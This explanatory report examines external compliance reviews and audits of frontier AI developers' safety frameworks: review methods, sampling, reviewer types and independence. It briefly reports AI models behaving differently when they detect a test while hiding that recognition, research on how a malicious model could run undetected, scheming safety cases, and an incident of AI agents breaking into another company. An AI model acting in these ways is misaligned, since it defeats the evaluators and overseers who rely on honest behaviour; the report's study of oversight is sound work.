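All twelve developers scored 0% on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. A developer could therefore keep its promise to bring in outsiders while controlling what they publish. An analyst who looked only at the audit scores would miss this gap, which is a good reason to split "external review" into several requirements.

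### Comparisons with the EU Code of Practice

The studies so far compare frameworks or companies with an ideal. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is a more practical standard. This voluntary code helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers severe risks, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

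The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares one part of the Code with what eight companies did. Under the Code, qualified independent evaluators must assess a model unless the developer has shown that it is comparably safe to an existing one, or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Developers must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, and must not store or analyse their tests without permission. The evidence came from company documents and a survey. For four of the companies it looked like this:

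| Subject | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Two, named | Nine, named | Used but not named | Used but not named |
| Access to the model | Versions from before release | Included versions without safety training or filters | Ordinary queries with safety filters off | Included versions without safety training or filters |
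| Longest continuous access | Not given | Two to three weeks | Three to five weeks | More than five weeks |
| Storage of evaluators' tests | None, for access through its programming interface | None on request, where technically feasible | None, unless agreed | None |

A single rating for "external testing" would hide most of the differences between developers. OpenAI named far more evaluators than xAI, but xAI reported giving longer access. OpenAI's outside tests finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, while xAI said its outside tests finished before it did so. Google DeepMind let outside organisations choose their methods, but its own staff judged how serious the results were and wrote the reports. An analyst might reasonably rate Google DeepMind as meeting the criterion for access but only partly meeting the one for independent reporting.

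The ratings would still involve judgement, because "adequate" access has no exact meaning. The Code's examples include a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In the comparison, none of the four companies reported giving evaluators access to these. That is a gap only if evaluators needed them to assess the risk in question.

The comparison found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max, though some may have taken place. Brundage and colleagues point out that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the Code. An analyst can still measure them against it, but a gap would not mean they had broken a commitment.

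Some requirements are harder still to check from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers the requirement to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text a model could process in cyber tests. For some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it also reported results from giving the model five attempts. Both measures are relevant, but to rate the requirement as met, an outsider would need to know what other methods were available and what Anthropic left out.

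Broader assessments have reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found that many companies partly followed emerging standards such as the Code, but not yet with the rigour, measurability or transparency those standards envisage. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time that winter. Their answers filled some gaps in the public record, though nobody outside the companies could verify many of the answers.

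By the summer 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. It recommended, for example, that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

It is too early to credit the Code with much improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose, found evidence that the Code had changed the substance of some disclosures. It did not attribute any change in the amount of transparency to the Code, because the Code was so recent. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was also an author of the Code, but this cautious finding gives little sign that he was promoting it.

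### Preparing for ISO/IEC 42001

A company can also run a gap analysis to prepare for certification to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. Its requirements include assessing the risks from the organisation's AI systems, assigning responsibilities and carrying out internal audits.

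The company goes through the standard clause by clause and looks for evidence that it already meets each requirement. It might find that it assesses risks before every launch but has never written down who approves the assessment. The company can easily fix this before the audit, but an auditor who found it might delay the certificate. The company also has to decide which products and activities the certificate will cover. Customers should check this, because a certificate for one product is little evidence about another.

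An outside certification body then audits the company in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read the company's documents and judge whether its system is complete enough to audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company runs the system as described. If the developer with the biology filter had included its monthly tests in the system, the auditors might find a written testing procedure in stage 1 and then discover in stage 2 that nobody had followed it in March.

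Neither stage requires the auditors to attack the filter themselves or determine whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The auditors also do not decide whether the developer has set its capability thresholds correctly.

Anthropic is among the developers that hold the certificate. It presents certifications of this kind as independent validation of its risk frameworks, which somewhat overstates what they show. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a working system for managing AI, but not that it has kept the specific promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

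### Promises on paper and what companies do

An analysis of a company's published documents can give the opposite result from an analysis of its practice. It will underrate a developer that has excellent safeguards but a short, vague framework, and overrate one that writes good promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may be too high or too low. They mention that xAI had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests.

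Anthropic's 25% for internal audit may be too low. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, so the company presumably carries out some that its safety framework does not describe. Those audits may have little to do with catastrophic risks, but an analyst who read only the framework could not tell.

The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because Meta's framework was more explicit about how its models might cause harm and how it would monitor them after release. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be fair because they measure different things. Evidence of a company's conduct should carry more weight in deciding whether to trust it, but the scores for documents are more useful for drafting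 a better framework.

Analyses of what developers do in practice are much rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the shortage of outside compliance assessments partly to how new most frameworks are, how little information is public and the lack of standardised external audits. The comparisons with the EU Code show more about practice than the frameworks alone do, but they still depend heavily on what companies publish or write in a survey.

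It is unclear whether any developer has published a full gap analysis of its own practice, with a rating and evidence for every requirement. Anthropic's self-graded Frontier Safety Roadmap is a partial example. Its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The sections on risk assessment, security and public reporting list the company's activities and the related commitments, but don't rate any commitment as met, partial or absent. For example, readers can learn that Anthropic commissions outside tests, but not whether it missed any it had promised.

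Developers have understandable reasons to keep a full analysis private. A list of unrepaired security gaps would help an attacker, and admitting a breach could create legal trouble. But a developer could still publish a redacted version that gives the number of critical requirements it has not met, the date by which it expects to meet each one, and the name of whoever checked the evidence, while keeping the technical details for a reviewer.

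## How does an outside compliance review work, step by step?

Outside reviews of safety frameworks are so new that much of the writing about them consists of proposals. In a detailed proposal, Homewood and colleagues break a review into a series of choices about who conducts it, what the reviewer sees and how they grade it, who learns the result, how the company responds to a bad result, and when it repeats the review. They did not try the method on a developer or measure its effect, and their evidence that reviews improve compliance comes from research on auditing in other settings.

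Suppose a developer's framework includes the rule that "no model is deployed before its dangerous-capability tests are signed off". In six of the developer's 60 deployment decisions over the past year, the model went into use before anyone had signed off on the tests. Nobody outside the company knows this, but a compliance review could find it.

### Scope and contract

The developer and the reviewer first agree which version of the framework, time period and parts of the company the review will cover, and which commitments were already due. A narrow scope can hide a breach. If four of the six early deployments were internal and the contract covers only public releases, the reviewer can find at most two. The developer also has to consider expertise and independence when choosing a reviewer.

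The contract then sets the terms of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses contracts for embedded evaluators, but much of its advice also suits a compliance review. It recommends that the two sides settle access, the handling of secrets, the evaluator's independence and legal protections before the work starts. If the evaluator asks for something extra, the developer should either provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. A reviewer could then list each refusal in the report so that readers know which conclusions rest on incomplete evidence.

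### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might use into four kinds. Applied to the sign-off rule, they would help in different ways:

| Kind | Examples | What the reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the company means to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements, interviews with executives | Who is supposed to sign off |
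| Procedural: how it turns those intentions into procedures | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | Whether a sign-off procedure exists and when people say they signed |
| Operational: how staff carry out the procedures | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, walkthroughs of a task from start to finish | Whether staff take the sign-off seriously or work around it |
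| Technical: the models and the systems that run them | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | When the model really went into use and which tests it had completed |

The reviewer learns most by comparing different kinds of evidence. For example, a log might show that employees started using a model on a Friday, before the approval email dated the following Monday and the launch ticket dated that Tuesday.

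Homewood and colleagues count logs as procedural in their discussion but list system logs as technical in their table. A contract should therefore name the logs. Otherwise, a developer could grant "procedural" access and withhold the records that would reveal an early deployment.

Deeper access also has drawbacks. Tickets and logs can contain trade secrets or personal data, and staff who know a reviewer will read their messages may discuss awkward subjects elsewhere.

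### Three ways to assess compliance

The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written in the framework, either as pass/fail or on a scale such as compliant, partly compliant and non-compliant. Outsiders can easily check the grades against the published text. But the sign-off rule does not specify whether an internal trial counts as a deployment, whether a draft test report is enough or who may sign, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite results.

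Alternatively, the developer or a firm it hires can translate the framework into controls. For each commitment, it lists the objectives that must be met and designs controls to achieve them. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls for each objective. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) remains accurate after the model's release. The controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of threats.

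Controls are easier to follow than general promises, and a failed control points to what needs fixing. But they take more work to prepare, and a rigid set can become outdated as the risks change. A developer that writes its own controls may also be tempted to write easy ones. For example, it could satisfy a control requiring two designated monitors even if neither did any monitoring. The reviewer should therefore first ask whether meeting every control would fulfill the commitment.

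The third method grades the maturity of a process on five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized". The target is often the third level, at which the company has fully defined the process and follows it consistently. Maturity grading suits ongoing activities, such as forecasting when models will reach a capability threshold. It suits absolute rules less well, because a developer with a mature sign-off process could still have released one untested model. Homewood and colleagues think maturity grading probably goes further than a compliance review needs.

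### From a promise to a pass rule

Before checking the sign-off rule with controls, the developer and reviewer must define its terms. They might agree that a deployment begins when anyone outside the team that built and tested the model, including other employees, first uses it. The tests are those the framework requires for that version of the model. A sign-off is a dated approval by a named officer who has seen the results and does not run the launch.

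They could then write five controls:

| Control | Evidence | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer registers every deployment | The register, compared with server logs | Every model version in the logs appears in the register |
| Staff complete the required tests on the version they will deploy | Test results showing the version's identifier | Every required test has a result for that version |
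| The authorised officer signs before first use | The signed record, the time of first use and an interview with the officer | The signature is earlier, and the officer had the results |
| The release system blocks any model without a sign-off | An attempt by the reviewer to release a harmless dummy model | The system refuses |
| Staff report every exception to the board | The exceptions log and board minutes | The board received every exception, and the reviewer counts each as a breach |

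Because the commitment is worded as "no model", the developer complies only if the sign-off came before first use in every deployment. If every sign-off was on time but the release system let the dummy model through, the reviewer should report that the developer complied but that its control is weak. If records are missing, the reviewer may have to report that compliance can't be determined, which Homewood and colleagues allow.

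The reviewer should also record how serious each breach was, since a signature that came an hour late is much less worrying than a launch with no tests.

The five controls don't establish that the tests were sound. For the most important launches, a reviewer could add what the Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls a "confirmatory" assessment, in which an outsider examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions.

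### What a sample can miss

Suppose the reviewer has time for only 10 of the 60 decisions and picks them at random. The first has a 54 in 60 chance of being compliant. If it is, the second has a 53 in 59 chance, and so on until the tenth, with a 45 in 51 chance. The probability that all ten are compliant is:

54/60 × 53/59 × … × 45/51 ≈ 0.32

The reviewer would therefore find nothing wrong about 32% of the time, although the developer broke its rule in one decision out of ten. With a sample of 25, the figure falls to about 3%. Rarer breaches are harder to catch:

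| Breaches among 60 decisions | Sample of 10 misses all | Sample of 25 misses all | Sample of 40 misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 57% | 19% | 3% |
| 1 | 83% | 58% | 33% |

The bottom row is the most worrying for a safety framework. A developer might follow the rule for 59 routine decisions and break it once, for its most capable model in the week a competitor launched. A reviewer who sampled 25 decisions would more likely than not miss the violation.

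Financial auditors often accept some deviations. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, an auditor testing a control might tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, or of 10% or more when also planning to rely on other evidence. Six breaches in 60 is a rate of 10%. A payment without a recorded approval may still be correct, so that tolerance makes sense for payments, but it makes little sense for a rule that a developer could break once with catastrophic results.

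With only 60 decisions, the reviewer should check them all. Sampling is more useful for many small events, such as the permissions that a company grants to thousands of AI agents. If time is short, the reviewer could examine every launch of a new leading model and sample the minor updates. The reviewer must also choose the sample, because the percentages above are meaningless if the developer picks the files.

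Even a complete check of the register would miss a deployment that nobody had registered. Auditors have the same problem with accounts. The PCAOB standard says they cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests, for example, starting from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. At an AI developer, the reviewer would start from the server logs and check that each model has an entry in the register.

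### Reporting the result

The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, though Brundage and colleagues stress that it should not gain undue influence over the conclusions. Homewood and colleagues write that the developer can then disclose nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned follow-up. It can also give different versions to different readers, such as a full report to its board and a summary to the public.

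Announcing only that a review took place could mislead people, because the invented developer could truthfully announce this even after a reviewer had found all six breaches.

The developer and the reviewer often agree in the contract, before there are any findings, on who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes such negotiations over embedded evaluators in autumn 2026. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information without seeking approval rights over the full text, and lets evaluators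 disclose whether it made major redactions.

A developer's right to approve the report is much harder to defend than a right to redact it. If the developer can block a report, readers cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects good practice or a successful negotiation. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

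### Responding to a breach

If the reviewer finds a breach, the developer can continue as before or delay certain actions until it complies, either in key areas or everywhere. Homewood and colleagues suggest defining these actions and areas before the review. The hypothetical developer might promise to launch nothing new until its release system blocks unsigned models. Promising to wait for full compliance would create the strongest incentive to comply, but a late form in an unrelated department could then delay a launch.

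Their middle option would let the developer choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with, so a company under pressure could dispute an unwelcome finding and launch anyway. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest making a senior employee accountable for the response, sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and having the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and how it is progressing. The reviewer should also test the repair, in this case by trying again to release an unsigned dummy model.

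### When to review

Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews that a company commissions when it likes, reviews at fixed intervals and reviews triggered by an event such as a planned release. A company that chooses the timing can wait until it expects a good result, which fixed dates prevent. Staff are more careful when they expect a review, so holding one before a major release means they will be most careful when the risk is highest. But the developer may resist because the review could delay the release.

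Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. They also list unannounced assessments as an option. A yearly review can still cover the whole year if the evidence survives, so the contract should require the developer to keep its logs. Otherwise, a reviewer who arrives in December may not be able to tell when in January a model went into use.

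### Three packages

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
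| Assessment | Framework text as it stands | A few light controls | A full set of controls |
| Public disclosure | That the review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Private disclosure to key outsiders | None | A summary report | Detailed results |
| Response to a breach | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
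| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review of the hypothetical developer could detect that nobody was responsible for sign-offs, or that the board had never discussed them. It would probably miss all six early deployments, unless one appeared in the board minutes or the company's publications revealed the dates. The public would learn only that a review had taken place.

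The more ambitious review could find missing approvals and approvals dated after the official launch. An interviewee might also mention that teams sometimes start using a model early. But without technical evidence, the reviewer could not reliably detect a backdated approval or an unregistered internal deployment, and could not test whether the release system blocks anything.

In a comprehensive review, the reviewer could compare the register with the logs and would have a good chance of finding all six, if the contract covered internal use and the reviewer checked every decision. The reviewer could still miss a deployment on a system the company had not disclosed. Even a perfect result would not show whether the tests were demanding enough, which an adequacy review would assess.

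Homewood and colleagues allow companies to mix the packages, but some combinations would waste money, such as hiring technical experts who are allowed to read only organisation charts, or writing detailed controls without the evidence to test them. They believe leading developers could manage either of the first two packages for a first review. The more ambitious of the two is a much better place to start, because the minimalist one would produce almost no evidence about a company's conduct.

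### Objections and replies

Many commitments are too vague to grade. OpenAI's first framework, for example, described its risk thresholds as speculative and subject to refinement. Homewood and colleagues reply that developers can replace optional wording with conditions. A company could state when it must consult outside experts instead of saying that it "may". Reviewers can also list the commitments that need clearer wording. This would help a developer that wants clarity, but one that benefits from vague wording has little reason to change it. The best response for reviewers is to publish how many commitments they could not grade.

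Leaks are a more immediate worry for developers. A reviewer may see security systems, release schedules and details of how a company trains its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though this doesn't show how likely a given review is to cause a leak. They recommend vetting reviewers, giving each person access only to what they need, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators included having company employees watch them work and barring them from working at two developers at once. A review may also improve security by finding weaknesses.

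Reviews also cost money and staff time. Homewood and colleagues do not estimate the total cost, but note that some expenses stay the same however narrow the review, so they would burden smaller companies more. A company can reduce the burden by appointing one person to coordinate the review, involving its lawyers early and checking its own compliance first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how a company could staff such internal checks while balancing secrecy with independence. Cost is a weak reason for developers of the most capable models to refuse a review, though it may be a good reason to limit how often they repeat the most intensive parts.

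Staff may be unwilling to talk because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or stand to gain financially from a launch. But Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions about what staff may share. Some of these conflict with the measures against leaks, since an interview isn't private if a company employee is watching.

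A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard this problem can be. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI denied punishing them for raising concerns or working with outsiders, and said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

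The public evidence does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer a reviewer's questions. A developer could reduce that fear by stating in writing, before the review, what staff may disclose and to whom, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

Finally, a review can give false assurance. A reviewer may lack information or expertise, or may go easy on a client in the hope of more work. Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers adequate access, combining firms with different skills and avoiding reviewers who sell the company other services. They add that firms have reputations to protect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly pursue its own aims. It recommends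 that reviewers try to break the developer's argument. A compliance reviewer can take the same approach by looking for deployments missing from the register.

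## Who can review an AI developer, and how independent are they?

No single type of organisation has everything needed to review an AI developer. Accounting firms have long experience of checking whether companies follow rules but know little about advanced AI, while the specialists who test AI models have rarely checked whole companies. Those specialists also depend on developers for access to the models, and sometimes for money.

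### Six types of reviewer

Homewood and colleagues rate six types of organisation on five criteria:

| Reviewer | Knowledge of advanced AI | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
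| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Consultancies | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These are the researchers' own judgements from 2025, and their co-authors included someone from METR, one of the evaluation organisations.

The Big Four accounting firms have the best ratings overall. In 2017 they audited every company in the S&P 500, and they are used to handling confidential records for banks and defence clients. But they may not want the work, because the market could be too small to justify the risk to their reputations.

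AI evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models well and already work with developers. AI audit firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI understand the models less well. Several are good at turning a company's policies into working procedures, but they mostly assess businesses that use AI, which need less security than a developer protecting its model weights.

Security audit firms could test the protections around those weights, though they may be less able to judge how a company makes decisions. Law firms often run internal investigations and interview staff well. In many jurisdictions, legal privilege can also protect their findings from disclosure. Homewood and colleagues count this protection as an advantage, but it could also help a developer hide a breach. Consultancies handle confidential information well but offer little that the Big Four lack.

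### Joint teams

The obvious solution is to combine two types of reviewer, such as an accounting firm and an evaluation organisation. The developer could hire them separately, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts part of the work.

Joint teams cost more to set up, and it can become unclear who is responsible for the result. Suppose an accounting firm confirms that an executive signed off on a model's tests before launch, and an evaluation organisation confirms that the tests were sound. If the developer had run those tests on an earlier version of the model, both findings would still be correct, and each reviewer could say that checking the version was the other's job.

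Brundage and colleagues would give one lead auditor responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does everything. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, as it has in financial auditing. But an accounting firm leading the audit would still have to vouch for technical work it may not fully understand.

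An audit team may also need to be large. Maurice Chiodo is a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In September 2026, he argued in an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

### Four levels of assurance

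Even an excellent audit team can reach only a weak conclusion if it has two weeks and sees only what the developer shows it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. The levels do not measure how safe a developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
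|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | The auditor found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, decision records, interviews across departments | The company followed its release procedure for this deployment | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
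| AAL-3: high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

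The difference between the first two levels is especially important for compliance. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for what it does, and might see only the written rules for releasing a model. An AAL-2 auditor would examine records of actual decisions and could find some breaches of those rules.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, roughly and with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

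The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice by the end of 2025, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as among the first audits to reach it. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It predicted that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026, and said that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

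Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the idea. They are candid about the limits of AAL-1, however, and concede that it would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

### What developers want from outsiders

Developers describe a narrower role for outside reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practices among its member companies, so it is best read as the developers' position. It gives outside assessments three functions:

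- confirmation, in which an assessor checks the developer's own tests, for example by repeating those with results close to a threshold
- robustness, in which an assessor applies different methods or tries to break the safeguards
- supplementation, in which outsiders provide skills or staff that the developer lacks

Supplementation is useful, but it isn't an independent check. A biologist who helps a developer design a test is working as a contractor, and would be checking their own work if they later confirmed that the test was sound. The Frontier Model Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of the open-ended testing it describes under robustness. Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors aren't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

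The Forum would give assessors only the minimum necessary information, while Brundage and colleagues want deep access and the freedom to change an audit's scope as problems emerge. Developers have good reason to fear leaks, but a company that decides which information is necessary can keep a reviewer from finding problems without refusing any request outright. The Forum presents outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, and notes that few organisations can carry them out rigorously and securely.

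### The shortage of reviewers

In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no third party that could perform a strong audit of the company. They said such an audit seemed like "a fabricated option" and that its absence did not reflect a lack of ambition. A METR employee replied that METR's capacity was indeed limited and that it could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading developer at short notice, but thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

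Events since then suggest that both were partly right. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' reasoning and to non-public evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a malicious model could run there undetected. Once developers offered more access, METR used it. But the review was still far from AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues called at least very difficult in January 2026.

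There are still few qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the end of 2025, specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Conventional security auditors are much easier to find, though few specialise in threats specific to AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the skills.

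Reviewers are also short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It narrowed its work to fit, then got only four days, according to its own disclosure, cited in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

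Limits on access waste some of that time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described researchers who shared a single connection to a model and reached their individual usage caps before they could finish large tests. The computing costs of good security tests were also becoming prohibitive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The SecureBio case supports his view, because an evaluator with any leverage would probably not have accepted a fifth of the recommended time.

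### Immature methods

More time would not solve every problem with testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents. "It's a mess," she said. Neither thinks testing is useless, and Mallen pointed to fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

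A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Such changes in behaviour could be a particular problem for an embedded evaluator, whom a model might mistake for an employee.

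Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no indication that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past conversations don't help evaluators anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since samples are better evidence of how a model has behaved, while designed tests are better for dangers that have not yet occurred.

These weaknesses matter less for a compliance review, because it checks facts such as when an executive signed a form, which do not depend on whether a model recognises a test.

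Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for reviewing more than the model, because many risks depend on a company's procedures and some arise while it uses a model internally, long before release. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument about timing is sound.

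### What a developer can hold over its reviewer

A developer usually chooses its own reviewer. According to Brundage and colleagues, this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries because a company can shop around for a lenient auditor. Even if a contract protects a reviewer until the end of the current review, the AI developer can decline to offer another review. Contracts can limit this power by running for several years and by specifying when the developer may withdraw access.

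Payment is the most familiar source of pressure on reviewers. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from consulting for it, and ignored signs of fraud. They warn that small assessors could come to depend on a single AI company.

Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. Only twelve developers have published safety frameworks, so a specialist reviewer would have to work for most of them or earn income from other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

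METR is funded by donations rather than fees. However, AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, and METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Refusing money is therefore not enough to make a nonprofit independent if it needs access to do its work.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, are tied to AI companies through wealthy donors and through staff who move between the two. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

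In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. These criticisms are reasonable, and the Forum could fix most of the gaps with stricter disclosure rules. However, they are evidence of incentives to soften findings, not evidence that any evaluator has done so. METR, for example, publicly disagreed with Anthropic in 2026 about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

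Some reviewers also sell the developer other services. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership, which NPR called the field's first, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. Neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

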